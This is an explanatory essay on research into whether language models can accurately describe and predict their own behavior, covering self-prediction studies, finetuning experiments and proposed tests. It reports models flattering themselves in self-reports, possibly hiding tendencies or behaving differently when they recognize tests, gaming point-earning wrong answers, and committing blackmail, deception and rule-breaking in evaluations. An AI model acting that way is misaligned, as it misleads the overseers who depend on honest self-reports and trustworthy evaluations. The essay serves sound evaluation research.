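Comparing a model's self-description with its behavior is a more direct test than having another model follow the description. Blandfort and Pawar asked models how often they would do something, such as give in to a user who disagrees, and compared the answers with how often the models did it. They also finetuned models to predict their own single answers, which made the models much better at that but hardly any better at describing their tendencies.

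### Giving in, subject by subject

In one of the study's nine evaluations, a model answers questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects. After each answer, the user insists that a different option is correct. The model's rate for a subject is the share of its initially correct answers that it abandons, out of 20 questions.

Suppose a model gives in on 10 percent of astronomy questions and 40 percent of law questions. If it can predict its own behavior, it should predict a higher rate for law. Blandfort and Pawar score the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates across subjects. A score of 1 means the predicted and measured rates rise and fall exactly together. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject scores 0, because its predictions don't distinguish between subjects.

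Given only a description of the situation, Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never change a correct answer, whatever the subject. When it saw the exam questions, its predictions had a correlation of +0.20 with its behavior. The researchers predicted its behavior better, with a correlation of +0.37, by averaging how often other models gave in on each subject.

The other evaluations cover demographic bias, exam accuracy, choosing wrong answers that earn more points, using forbidden tools under pressure, breaking an airline's rules, handing customers over to a human, lying under pressure, and harmful acts such as blackmail. Each has several conditions, such as exam subjects or types of scenario, and the study measures a model's rate in each one. The study covers nine models from six companies. It tests three of them both with and without written reasoning and counts each version separately,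 for a total of twelve.

The measured rates are noisy. If a model's true rate for a subject is 30 percent, a sample of 20 questions could easily give 20 or 40 percent, so even a perfect self-predictor would score below 1. Blandfort and Pawar simulated repeated measurements to estimate the highest score the noise allows, which they call the noise ceiling. They dropped a model from an evaluation if its ceiling was below about 0.71, the point at which noise outweighs real differences between conditions.

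A model also can't demonstrate self-knowledge where every model behaves alike. To estimate how much of a model's behavior is its own, the researchers calculated

self-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is about 0.56. The share was about 0.04 for exam accuracy, since models mostly do poorly on the same subjects, but about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules. These are rough upper limits that depend on which models are in the comparison. Still, they show that there was plenty for a model to know about itself on several evaluations.

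### Asking about "you" and about AI agents in general

Blandfort and Pawar's main control keeps the information the same and changes whom the question is about. Instead of how often "you" would do something, it asks how often "capable AI agents in general" would. These are the average correlations with the tested model's behavior:

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, asked about itself | +0.04 |
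| Description of the situation, asked about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured rates on other conditions | +0.19 |
| Exact test questions, asked about itself | +0.24 |
| Exact test questions, asked about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Exact test questions, average of other models' answers about themselves | +0.35 |
| Average of other models' measured behavior | +0.53 |

Self-simulation is most likely to work when the model sees the exact test questions. The model considers one question at a time, including the user's objection if there is one, and predicts what it would do. The researchers then average its predictions over 20 questions. The model doesn't have to invent typical situations or keep count, but it still did no better when asked about itself than when asked about AI agents in general. The difference was −0.03, with an interval from −0.10 to +0.03.

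The last two rows of the table are weaker evidence against self-knowledge than they look. Averaging several models' answers cancels some of their errors, so the average could be more accurate than the self-predictions of a model that knows itself moderately well. The +0.53 comes from measuring other models on the same conditions, so it measures how similarly the models behave. Blandfort and Pawar don't treat it as a score that self-prediction has to beat.

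A model might also answer the question about AI agents by simulating itself, especially if the description of the situation says "you" throughout. The researchers therefore rewrote everything except the test questions in the third person. Six smaller models then scored +0.37 when the final question was about themselves and +0.38 when it was about AI agents. These results don't fully rule out self-simulation, because a model that reads a test question may start working out its own answer however the surrounding text is worded.

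A more informative test is whether a model predicts its own behavior better than other models' behavior, as it should if it simulates itself. The models' predictions from the exact questions correlated with their own behavior at +0.27 and with other models' behavior at +0.25. Preliminary data had shown a clearer advantage on exam accuracy. Even when the researchers asked a model about another model by name, its answers fit its own accuracy (+0.28) better than the other model's (+0.21). Simulation theorists would expect the same pattern in people who predict others by imagining themselves in the same position. But on the final test data, the models' advantage in predicting their own exam accuracy fell from +0.17 to +0.03.

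The models didn't predict better from their own records either. When six models each read the records of all six, their predictions scored +0.24 from their own record and +0.25 from the others'. The one small positive result was that predictions from the exact questions contained some information that the average behavior of other models did not, with a partial correlation of +0.12. That information could be self-knowledge, or it could come from details in the questions that the average doesn't capture.

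Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models mostly describe AI assistants in general, and suggest that the models learned this picture from text about such assistants. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) reports quick experiments on newer models, with results that fit this explanation. Without a system prompt, the latest Claude and OpenAI models correctly identified their family but not their version. Claude Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5, a lower-tier model, gave similar estimates of their own capability. Variengien suspects that models' ideas about themselves come more from text about earlier models than from their own experience in training.

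However, a model's description of itself can be distinctive rather than generic and still be wrong. In Contreras's 25-model questionnaire study, every model rejected a deferential description of itself, but Grok 4.20 and Llama 4 Maverick described themselves in nearly the opposite way from another group of models. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it the most guarded of the nine models they compared.

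Self-predictions can also be stable without being accurate. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated their questions, the predictions were highly consistent, with reliabilities between 0.8 and 0.95. Kocielnik and colleagues made models' self-reports more consistent across conversations by assigning personas, but this didn't make the reports match behavior. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared how strongly each model agreed with statements about itself to the choices it made in matching situations. The relationship was inconsistent, and negative for several traits.

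### How far the weak scores can be trusted

The scores measure how well a model predicts where it will misbehave, but not whether it can predict if it will misbehave at all. In nine cases, the researchers had to drop a model from an evaluation because it didn't do the harmful thing in any condition. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, for example, never chose the harmful act in the blackmail and similar scenarios. If these models had predicted "I would never do that", they would have been right about the test, but a correlation can't measure that accuracy.

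The models might also have behaved well because they recognized the test. All nine evaluations are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Familiarity with the questions should make self-prediction easier, which makes the weak results more convincing. But if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, the measured rates don't show how it would behave in ordinary use.

The evidence on stronger models is limited, and models more capable than those tested have since come out. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, the self-reports of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were only 0.02 better than those of smaller models. The interval runs from −0.12 to +0.17, so the true difference could be zero or fairly large. Across all twelve entries, models with higher exam scores tended to report their tendencies somewhat better (a correlation of 0.48),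 but with so few models this could be chance.

Long tasks raise a different problem. In the airline evaluation, a customer keeps demanding something the rules forbid, and the model can take up to 40 steps. The predictor sees only the start of the conversation, so a prediction may be wrong because the model can't predict what the customer will say, even if it can accurately describe how it responds to pressure.

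The results are clearer on the five evaluations without long tasks, where the model saw everything relevant. On four of them, asking about AI agents in general worked at least as well as asking about the model itself, and on the fifth, exam accuracy, it was only 0.03 worse. On the two airline evaluations, asking about the model worked better, with correlations of +0.11 and +0.22, compared with −0.09 and +0.02 for asking about AI agents. These correlations come from only seven conditions per model, so they are weak evidence of self-knowledge, but the evidence against self-knowledge is also weakest on these two evaluations.

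### The flattering first person

The word "you" did consistently make the answers more favorable. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehavior, models predicted lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points when they had only a description and by 9 points when they saw the exact questions. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted slightly higher scores for themselves, so they weren't just giving lower numbers whenever they read "you". The effect disappeared on the measure of demographic bias, where neither a high nor a low number looks better. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it needs confirmation.

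Models are biased in their own favor relative to what they say about others, but they can still underestimate themselves. Working from a description, models underestimated their own exam accuracy by 8 points and that of AI agents in general by 15. This agrees with Variengien's finding that recent models underestimate their capabilities.

The first-person question also changed the form of the answers. When the researchers asked about "you", 72 percent of the smaller models' answers were exactly zero, compared with 49 percent when only the subject of the final question was changed to AI agents. Models often answered the question about themselves by stating a policy, such as "I would not", and the question about AI agents by estimating a frequency. A stated policy resembles a bare trait in an abstract self-model. If a model bases its predictions only on "I don't give in to pressure", it will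 predict zero for every exam subject and miss any pattern in when it gives in.

The denials became stronger when the researchers described the misbehavior more explicitly. Given a general description, a Gemini model predicted that it would choose wrong answers for extra points about 75 percent of the time. Its average prediction fell to zero after the researchers explained how the test defined this behavior.

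Models might know their tendencies and hide them. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a technique from surveys on sensitive topics. The model sees a list of behaviors and says only how many of them it would do. Comparing its counts for lists with and without the sensitive behavior reveals its answer about that behavior. These predictions did not correlate with what the models did. Asking in slang, with a reassurance that models do this all the time, produced informative answers about using forbidden tools from Llama 4 Maverick, but not from the other models. So hiding may explain some denials, but making it easier to admit bad behavior didn't generally uncover hidden self-knowledge.

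Personality questionnaires have a similar problem. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, note that models can drift toward socially preferred answers when they seem to be under evaluation. They built a questionnaire of 30 pairs of statements, matched within each pair to sound equally desirable, so that a model can't look good just by picking the nicer one. Blandfort and Pawar also used comparisons, asking models in which of two situations they would be more likely to misbehave. The answers correlated with behavior at +0.22, compared with +0.04 for direct self-reports.

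The Cornell students also made flattering predictions about themselves, but in Epley and Dunning's later research, people's self-predictions helped distinguish those who would act from those who wouldn't. The models' self-predictions were flattering too, but did very little to distinguish one model's behavior from another's. A developer who wants to know how a model will behave would therefore learn about as much by asking it how AI agents in general would behave, and would get a less flattering answer.

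### Training on single answers

Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder and colleagues' training with four models and about 30,000 examples, each a question about a property of the model's reply to one prompt, such as its second word. They then tested whether the models could predict single replies to prompts from new categories of behavior, and whether they could describe their tendencies on the evaluations above when given only a description.

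| Model | Single replies predicted correctly, before → after | Correlation of tendency reports with behavior, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | +0.18 → +0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | +0.13 → +0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | +0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | +0.02 → +0.04 |

Always guessing the most common answer would have been right about 38 to 43 percent of the time, so every model learned a substantial amount about its own replies, but none learned much about its tendencies. We would expect this if the training taught self-simulation, which covers one case at a time, while reports about tendencies depend on an abstract self-model or a generic model.

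Besides covering different numbers of situations, the two tests involve different behaviors, and giving in to a user is much harder to simulate than the second word of a reply. When the models received the exact test questions, they predicted one case at a time and the researchers averaged the results. If adding up many cases were the only obstacle, training should have improved these tendency predictions. They barely changed for Llama (+0.45 to +0.50) or Qwen (+0.23 to +0.24), and got slightly worse for Gemma and DeepSeek. At least part of the failure therefore seems to come from the kind of behavior the models had to predict.

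More varied training may generalize further. The two small models in *Would this change your answer?* trained on predictions about unexpected behaviors from real user conversations. They also improved on a test neither had trained on, which measured whether they could predict if removing a planted hint would change their answer. But each prediction was still about one conversation, not a general tendency.

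### Training on rates

Blandfort and Pawar also trained models to predict their own tendencies, using yes-or-no questions from 151 categories of behavior. In each training example, they showed the model several questions of one type and asked how many times out of 100 it would say yes to questions like these. The correct answer was the model's own measured rate, such as 83.

They tested the models on the acquiescence gap, which varies a lot from model to model. Suppose a model endorses taking risks 70 percent of the time when endorsing it means answering "yes", but only 50 percent of the time when it means answering "no". Its gap is 20 points, which measures how much the model favors the word "yes". Other models' gaps don't help much in predicting this one, so a generic model should do poorly.

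On 40 categories held out of training, the correlation between the predicted and actual gaps rose from 0.46 to 0.93 for Llama-3.3-70B, from 0.76 to 0.95 for Gemma, from 0.76 to 0.85 for Qwen2.5-72B, and from −0.17 to 0.72 for DeepSeek. Models can thus learn to report some of their tendencies accurately.

The gains didn't carry over well to the nine evaluations. Self-reports about demographic bias improved for all four models, even after the researchers subtracted the part of the gain they attributed to the models' behavior becoming more typical. However, they elsewhere describe Llama's and Qwen's behavior on this evaluation as too noisy to score. Self-reports about exam accuracy and giving in to users did not improve consistently, and Gemma's reports about giving in became less accurate (from −0.11 to −0.34). Predictions from the exact questions also did not improve consistently.

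Blandfort and Pawar conclude that training a model to predict either single answers or rates improves only the kind of prediction it was trained on. They tested whether models trained on single answers could report tendencies, but not whether models trained on rates could predict single answers, so the evidence is weaker for the second case.

### What one forward pass contains

Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that the two abilities differ because a model's activations may already represent properties of its upcoming reply. Finetuning would then only have to connect a readout to those activations, which would explain why training on single answers works quickly and produces large gains.

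Predicting a rate across many situations is different because no single forward pass covers them all. The model's weights determine how it will respond to each of a thousand objections, but the number of times it would give in may not exist anywhere in its activations. If so, finetuning can't teach the model to report that number from its activations, and can only teach it to associate a type of question with a number, as when a person memorizes "I give in about a third of the time". Single-answer training would therefore improve self-simulation, while rate training would add entries to an abstract self-model.

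The hypothesis is untested, because Blandfort and Pawar measured only the models' outputs. They present it as an interpretation and propose experiments that could check it. It fits the poor transfer between the two kinds of training, but memorized numbers don't easily explain why rate-trained models did so well on categories they hadn't trained on. The new categories may have resembled old ones, or the models may have learned something more general about how readily they say yes.

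Some tendencies may also be present in every forward pass, like the constant push toward risk that finetuning on gambles can create. A general preference for "yes" could work the same way. It would be much harder for a model to detect that it gives in more often on law than on astronomy, because no constant push corresponds to that pattern. The important distinction might therefore be between uniform tendencies and ones that depend on the situation. The distinction between single answers and rates would then be only a rough guide to it.

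### Learning about a self that is changing

Training a model to describe itself changes the weights that also determine its behavior. Suppose a model answers yes to 83 percent of some type of question, and finetuning teaches it to report that figure. If the finetuning also lowers the actual rate to 70 percent, the description it learned is no longer true. Scoring the model against its training data would then overstate its self-knowledge, so Blandfort and Pawar measured each model's behavior again after training.

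The rate training changed Llama's acquiescence gaps by an average of 27 points, Qwen2.5-72B's by 12, Gemma's by about 5, and DeepSeek's by about 4. Qwen is the clearest example of predictions that still matched the old behavior better than the new. After training, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with its old gaps and 0.85 with its new ones. Llama's predictions seem to have mostly followed the change, correlating at 0.74 with its old gaps and 0.93 with its new ones.

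In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found conditions under which a model's self-predictions stay accurate as its behavior changes. They trained Qwen3-8B to say whether and how its answer would change if part of the prompt were missing. In one task, the prompt contains a multiple-choice question and a hint such as "Hint: A". Suppose the original model answers A with the hint and B without it. They therefore trained it to predict that removing the hint would change its answer to B. During training, the model stops following the hint and answers B either way. The correct self-prediction is now "no change", which contradicts the training data.

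To limit such changes, Guo and colleagues penalized the model for moving away from its original behavior:

loss = error in self-predictions + λ × KL(original behavior‖current behavior)

KL is again the distance between two sets of probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty reduced the change in behavior but didn't eliminate it. When the old and new behavior implied different predictions, the model's self-predictions matched the new behavior 79 percent of the time for hints, 82 percent for moral judgments and 63 percent for refusals. Without the penalty, behavior changed more, and the model's self-predictions fit its old behavior better than its new one.

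Like Binder and colleagues' experiment with changed behavior, this result favors self-simulation, or some other use of the model's current decision process, over stored facts for this type of prediction. Guo and colleagues think the training data has to remain mostly true of the model while it learns, because only then can the model reduce its errors by drawing on the process that produces its answers. When they controlled how much of the training data matched the model's current behavior, the effect appeared only when at least about 70 percent did. However, when they varied how quickly the model learned, some results didn't fit this explanation, so agreement between the data and the model's behavior is probably not the only condition.

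The self-predictions also reflected changes from other training. Guo and colleagues taught the model answers to nonsense questions while training it to predict its own behavior only on ordinary ones. The model then correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint from the nonsense questions 90.5 percent of the time. But each prediction in these experiments was about one change to one prompt. If a model's reports of how often it does something come from memorized numbers, they might not change with its behavior in the same way.

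## Behavioral tests that set the two routes against each other

Guo and colleagues found evidence of self-simulation by checking whether a model's self-predictions changed along with its behavior. Other changes can also distinguish the two routes, as long as each route would lead to a different result.

In the earlier notation, self-simulation gives g(π(ŝ)) and an abstract self-model gives h(T, s). An experimenter can change the policy π, the stored fact T, the length of the behavior, the situation s, or the time and computation available for the prediction. The table shows what effect each change should have if the agent uses only one route.

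| Change | With self-simulation | With an abstract self-model | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the behavior without describing the change | The prediction follows the new behavior at once | The prediction fits the old behavior until something updates the fact | Mainly models |
| Change only the self-description | The prediction stays the same | The prediction follows the new description | Both |
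| Make the behavior longer | The prediction takes longer or gets less accurate | Speed and accuracy change little | Both (speed in people, accuracy in models) |
| Make the situation unusual | The prediction still depends on the details | The prediction falls back on the agent's usual behavior | Mainly models, since people may imagine the situation badly |
| Limit time or computation | The prediction gets worse | The prediction changes little | Mainly people |

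### Changing the behavior or the description

Finetuning can change a model's behavior without any description of the change in the training data, as in Binder and colleagues' work with GPT-4o. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied how long a model's self-reports take to reflect such a change. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters with random tastes, as in the Macbeth experiment, and saved copies of the model during training. In an early copy, the model's choices already correlated with the intended tastes at 0.82, but its reports of those tastes correlated with its choices at only 0.25. In a later copy, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

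The delay is hard to explain if the model simulated choices to produce its reports, because it could already make the choices. A stored fact doesn't easily explain the result either, since nothing in the training described the tastes and it isn't clear what would have updated the fact. Gemma-4 31B learned to report its tastes without a delay, while two smaller Qwen models learned to choose well but ended up with reports that correlated negatively with their choices.

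It is harder to change a person's behavior without her noticing. Brain injuries sometimes do this, so Juskenaite and colleagues wanted to test patients soon after a personality change.

Changing only the self-description is easier. A researcher could give people false personality test results, telling half of them that they are unusually bold, and then ask everyone whether they would object in the meeting with the unfair manager. If the "bold" group predicts more objections but doesn't object more often, its predictions probably came from the description. The researcher also has to measure behavior, because people who believe they are bold may start to act that way.

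Putting a false description of a model in its prompt may not show whether it predicts its behavior from an abstract self-model or by simulating itself. The description could change the prediction in both cases, because a model that simulates itself would run its policy on a prompt containing the description. Finetuning the model on false statements about itself would avoid this problem if its behavior stayed the same.

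Evidence in the prompt can change a self-report even without a description. *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026) asked three small models what they would say if a steering vector pushed them toward an emotion such as joy. Some prompts also contained answers that the model had given while steered toward a different emotion, such as anger. These examples moved all three models' reports toward the wrong emotion, though the shift was small compared with the effect of steering the model. When the model first had to correctly identify the emotion behind the examples, the shift was close to zero.

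### Longer behavior, odd situations and less time

Suppose a simulation gets each step of a conversation right 95 percent of the time, and one wrong step spoils the rest. It will predict a twenty-step conversation correctly only about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). A fact such as "I usually end up giving the refund" may be equally useful for short and long conversations.

Chance affects how a long conversation with a language model unfolds. A researcher can allow for this by running the same conversation twice and checking how well one run predicts the other. With people, the researcher can time the predictions instead, although Pylyshyn's objection applies, since people may take longer to predict a longer event just because they know the real one takes longer. Timing reveals little about a language model's silent simulation, because every forward pass goes through the same layers.

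In one example, Zeng and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 to write code that finds the largest number in a list, and two of its five solutions used a loop. When they added an unusual instruction to create helper variables named `for_`, `while_` and `range_`, all five did. They also asked the model whether the instruction would make it switch to a loop. It answered no, reasoning that it would probably still use the built-in function `max()`. An accurate simulation would have reflected the effect of the variable names, but the model seems to have reasoned from what it, or any programmer, would usually do.

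Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, found nearly the opposite when the questions were unfamiliar. They trained ten small models to estimate, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to choose the correct option. A model could base this estimate on how well it usually does on similar questions, which would be an entry in an abstract self-model. Or it could work out its answer silently and check how strongly it favored one option. The researchers measured this second quantity as

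consistency = 1 − H/log M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for them. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 97 percent and each of the others 1 percent, its consistency is about 0.88. If the option it favors is wrong, its chance of being correct is only 0.01. A question that a model reliably gets wrong is therefore a conflict case.

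On arithmetic questions similar to the training questions, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with its accuracy (0.99) than with its consistency (0.84). On medical questions about topics absent from training, its confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Across more than 38,000 test questions, the models' confidence tracked accuracy less closely and consistency more closely as the questions became less like the training data.

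The agents in the table always use the same route, but these models apparently switched to a signal available for any question when they had no record for a type of question. However, Yax and colleagues did not test whether an outsider could predict a model's consistency equally well. Most models may be unsure about some questions, and a model could then estimate its consistency without simulating its own answer. The researchers also read the confidence from a trained probe, so the models never had to state it.

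A researcher could make simulation harder by having people predict within two seconds or while remembering a long number. Under that pressure, people may give up on simulating and use a stored fact instead of simulating badly. If so, their predictions should move closer to their trait ratings, and the priming method could check whether they still recall episodes.

Forbidding chain of thought limits a model's computation, but it prevents only written self-simulation. Blandfort and Pawar had three models predict their own behavior from the exact test questions, with and without written reasoning. Reasoning raised the correlation between predicted and actual behavior by 0.06 for GPT-5.5 and 0.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and lowered it by 0.03 for Claude Sonnet 5. When the question was about AI agents in general, the changes were +0.26, +0.28 and −0.05, respectively. If the models had used the extra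 computation to simulate themselves, we would expect it to help most with questions about themselves. But the comparison is imperfect because reasoning also changed the behavior the models had to predict.

### Estimating how often an agent simulates

Suppose a researcher finds 80 situations in which a woman's two routes give different answers about what she would do. The abstract answers come from a questionnaire about her traits. For the simulated answers, she imagines each scene in detail and reports what she does in it. Weeks later, she predicts what she would do in each situation, without being told how to decide. Her predictions match the simulated answer in 60 cases and the abstract answer in 20.

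The match rate is 0.75, but this isn't yet the share of predictions that she made by simulation. She may make slips, and the researcher may have recorded a route's answer wrongly. Suppose that, for either route, a prediction has a 10 percent chance of coming out as the other route's answer. If w is the share of predictions made by simulation, then

0.75 = 0.9w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1 + 0.8w

so w = 0.65/0.8, or about 0.81.

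With only 80 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.93. The estimate also depends on the assumed error rate: w would be 0.75 with no errors and about 0.92 with an error rate of 20 percent. Above 25 percent, the formula gives a share greater than 1, which is impossible. The researcher should therefore measure the error rate, for example by telling the person which route to use in some cases and checking how often her prediction matches the one that route should produce.

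The estimate applies only to cases where the two routes disagree. Someone might simulate when a situation feels unusual and otherwise use a stored fact, and the routes may disagree most often in unusual situations.

With a language model, the researcher can get the simulated answer by running the model on the actual prompt. But every correct prediction will match this answer, so the formula will count it as evidence of simulation, whatever its source.

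### When the prediction comes from somewhere else

The calculation assumes that every prediction comes from one of the two routes. Suppose instead that the person never simulates and predicts that she will do what most people would do. If her predictions match the simulated answers in 60 of the 80 situations, the formula will again give 0.81, although the true share of predictions made by simulation is zero.

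She might also use all three sources. Let a be the share of predictions from her abstract self-model and m the share from her generic model. With the same error rates for the two routes, and a generic model that agrees with the simulation 75 percent of the time, the match rate is

0.9w + 0.1a + 0.75m

If 52 percent of her predictions come from simulation, 12 percent from her self-model and 36 percent from her generic model, the result is 0.75. It is also 0.75 if the shares are 13, 3 and 84 percent, so more cases of the same kind would never reveal which mixture is right.

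*Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* makes a more general version of this argument. If researchers keep a model's internal state fixed and vary only the prompt, any pattern of reports, however accurate, could come from a mechanism that uses only the prompt. Researchers have to vary the state and the prompt separately and see which one the reports follow.

In the example with 80 cases, the researcher could also sort the situations by whether the simulated answer matches what most people would do. Someone who simulates should give the simulated answer about equally often in both groups. Someone who relies only on a generic model will give it in all 60 cases where most people would act that way, and in none of the other 20. Choosing equal numbers of both kinds from the start would be better still.

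A researcher can find out what a generic model would predict by asking people about their peers. According to an article in The Psychologist, people predict their peers' behavior more accurately than their own.

Cross-prediction is a similar control for models, but it works poorly if one model is better at predicting in general. Zeng and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models to predict how a change to a prompt would affect each other's answers. The stronger Qwen model predicted Llama's behavior better than Llama itself did. In another pair, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, models did have an advantage in predicting themselves. A model might have useful access to itself and still predict its own behavior less accurately than a more capable model does, so researchers should compare several models in both directions.

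Another control is to give the agent random tastes, which nobody could guess. Atkinson and colleagues found that even before training on the fictional characters, all but the smallest of their Qwen models reported tastes that matched their choices better than chance. The researchers suspect that common sense shaped both the choices and the reports. Common sense can't predict random tastes, so it can't explain any accuracy that appears after training.

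Blandfort and Pawar also tested whether models use self-knowledge when a question is about "you". They subtracted each model's answer about AI agents in general from its answer about itself, and compared the result with how far the model's real behavior differed from the average of other models. If the models were using self-knowledge, the two differences should be positively correlated. In four versions of the comparison, the correlations ranged from −0.03 to +0.05.

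Models can learn to report such differences. In another experiment, Blandfort and Pawar trained models to say how much more or less often than a typical model they would answer yes to a type of question. After training, the correlation between predicted and actual bias toward "yes" rose from 0.47 to 0.84 for Llama-3.3-70B and from −0.12 to 0.58 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A generic model of how language models behave can't easily explain these gains, but they could come from either newly stored facts or simulation.

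### Three tests for language models

Blandfort and Pawar propose three tests of their hypothesis that a forward pass contains information about a single answer but not about a rate. None requires looking inside the network. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full set of results.

One test compares a single overall estimate with many separate predictions. Researchers could show a model 20 law questions at once and ask how often it would give in to a user who disagrees. They could also ask about each question separately and average the predictions. The model has the same information both times. If it can simulate single cases but can't combine them, the average of the separate predictions should be more accurate. If it looks up a fact such as "I give in about a third of the time", the two methods should give about the same result.

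However, averaging would improve the predictions even if the model didn't simulate anything. If each of 20 predictions has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.4, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.4/√20, or about 0.09. Long prompts may also be harder for the model to process. Researchers could check for both problems by asking the model to predict another model's behavior in the same two ways. If separate questions improve those predictions just as much, the improvement isn't evidence of self-simulation.

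Another test would use written self-simulation, where the model writes its reply to the test question and then turns that reply into a prediction. If this worked much better than asking for the prediction directly, it would suggest that models can simulate themselves but don't do so unless told to.

One written reply is a sample of what the model might say. If the model gives in on a question 30 percent of the time, a sampled reply will match its next reply 58 percent of the time (0.3² + 0.7²). Always predicting that it will stand firm would be right 70 percent of the time. Written self-simulation should therefore be better at estimating rates than at predicting single replies, because the average of many sampled replies approaches the true rate.

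This works only if the model responds to the imagined situation as it would to the real one, and even slight differences between the two can make the prediction poor. Blandfort and Pawar had another model write scenarios similar to the ones in their evaluations, ran the tested models on them, and used the results as predictions. The same models acted in both, but their behavior in the scenarios correlated at only +0.14 with their behavior in the evaluations, though the correlation was +0.56 for the evaluation of harmful acts such as blackmail.

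If writing a reply does help, researchers still need to find out why. Chen and Chen ran useful controls, although their agents predicted the results of actions in a household game rather than their own choices. The agents wrote a note about what each possible action would lead to, then used the notes to choose. Chen and Chen replaced some notes with neutral text of the same length, a statement of what the action was for, or a note about a different action. For single decisions, the agents' own notes changed accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points, about as little as neutral text did, while notes about a different action lowered it by 5 to 8 points.

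Over whole games, the notes raised one model's success rate from 81.3 to 90.3 percent, but notes that only repeated what the model had seen earlier produced two thirds of this gain. Writing out a reply might likewise improve a self-prediction by reminding the model of something it already knows. A good version of the test would compare the model's own reply with neutral text, its reply to a different question, and another model's reply to the same question. If the other model's reply helps just as much, the gain doesn't depend on the model simulating itself.

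The remaining test is to score models trained on single answers and models trained on rates at both kinds of prediction. Blandfort and Pawar expect almost no transfer in either direction. Their results already show that training on single answers barely improves predictions of tendencies, so the main open question is whether training on rates improves predictions of single answers.

A lack of transfer could result from the training method. Zeng and colleagues found that finetuning on correct self-predictions didn't reliably help with other types of questions about the model's behavior. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own predictions when they are accurate, transferred better, though unevenly. A lack of transfer would be more convincing if it appeared with both methods, because a finetuned model might have information about itself that it can't express in an unfamiliar format.

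### When predicting changes the behavior

These tests are harder to interpret if making a prediction changes what the agent does. In 1980, the psychologist Steven Sherman asked students whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society, and 49 percent said they would. When later asked to do it, 31 percent agreed, compared with 4 percent of students who had not been asked for a prediction. The students had been too optimistic, but predicting made them more likely to help, so Sherman called such errors "self-erasing".

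Psychologists now call this the question-behavior effect. It is usually much smaller than in Sherman's experiment. Across 66 studies, the average effect was 0.14 standard deviations, and better-controlled studies found smaller effects. Two large trials, on cancer screening and organ donation, found no effect.

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for the question-behavior effect. Predicting an action may make people simulate it, so that it later feels easier to do. It may remind them of their attitudes, such as "I care about charity". Or they may feel uncomfortable if they don't do what they predicted. The first two explanations correspond roughly to self-simulation and abstract self-models, but the size of the effect doesn't show which one produced it. *A Meta-Analytic Synthesis of the Question-Behavior Effect* cites the psychologist Anthony Greenwald, who documented how rarely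 researchers establish one theory over its competitors in such cases.

With a language model, researchers can avoid the effect by asking for the prediction in one conversation and measuring the behavior in another. If both happen in the same conversation, the prediction becomes part of the prompt, as in Kocielnik and colleagues' experiments, where models answered questions about themselves before a task. People can't be relied on to forget a prediction, so with people, researchers need a comparison group that makes no prediction.

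A prediction can also make itself less likely to come true. Suppose you tell a friend that you will keep quiet at tomorrow's meeting with probability p, and that your real probability of keeping quiet then becomes

f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p

If you say that you are certain to speak up (p = 0), you get complacent and keep quiet 90 percent of the time. If you say that you are certain to keep quiet (p = 1), this annoys you so much that you do so only 30 percent of the time. Your prediction is accurate only if p = f(p):

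p = 0.9 − 0.6p

1.6p = 0.9

p = 0.5625

This value is called a fixed point, because announcing it produces the same probability. Any other announcement makes itself false.

Self-simulation has trouble finding this value. The situation you have to imagine now includes your own prediction, so you need p to run the simulation that is supposed to give you p. If you start by guessing 0 and imagine having announced it, you find that you would keep quiet with probability 0.9. Announcing 0.9 would change the probability to 0.36, announcing 0.36 would change it to 0.684, and so on. This is a regress, because each result requires another simulation.

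Here the regress converges, since each round reduces the distance from 0.5625 by 40 percent. Starting from 0, you would need eight rounds to get within 0.01, and each round would take many simulations, because one simulation shows a single outcome, not its probability. With f(p) = 1 − p, the guesses would alternate between 0 and 1 forever, although announcing 0.5 would be accurate. If you had to announce yes or no and always did the opposite, no prediction could be correct.

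Someone whose abstract self-model includes how her announcements affect her can avoid the regress, because she can solve the equation without simulating the meeting. Few people know this precisely, but even a rough belief such as "I relax once I've promised to speak up" would give her reason to lower her confidence.

Blandfort and Pawar describe drift after finetuning as a fixed-point problem too. Finetuning the original model, M₀, on a record of its behavior produces a new model, M₁, whose behavior may differ from that record. Researchers could finetune M₀ again on a record of M₁'s behavior to produce M₂, and continue until the latest model's behavior matches the record used to train it. Blandfort and Pawar ran only one round. Gemma-4-31B, whose behavior changed little, came close to a fixed point, but nobody knows whether further rounds would bring a model like Llama-3.3-70B to one.

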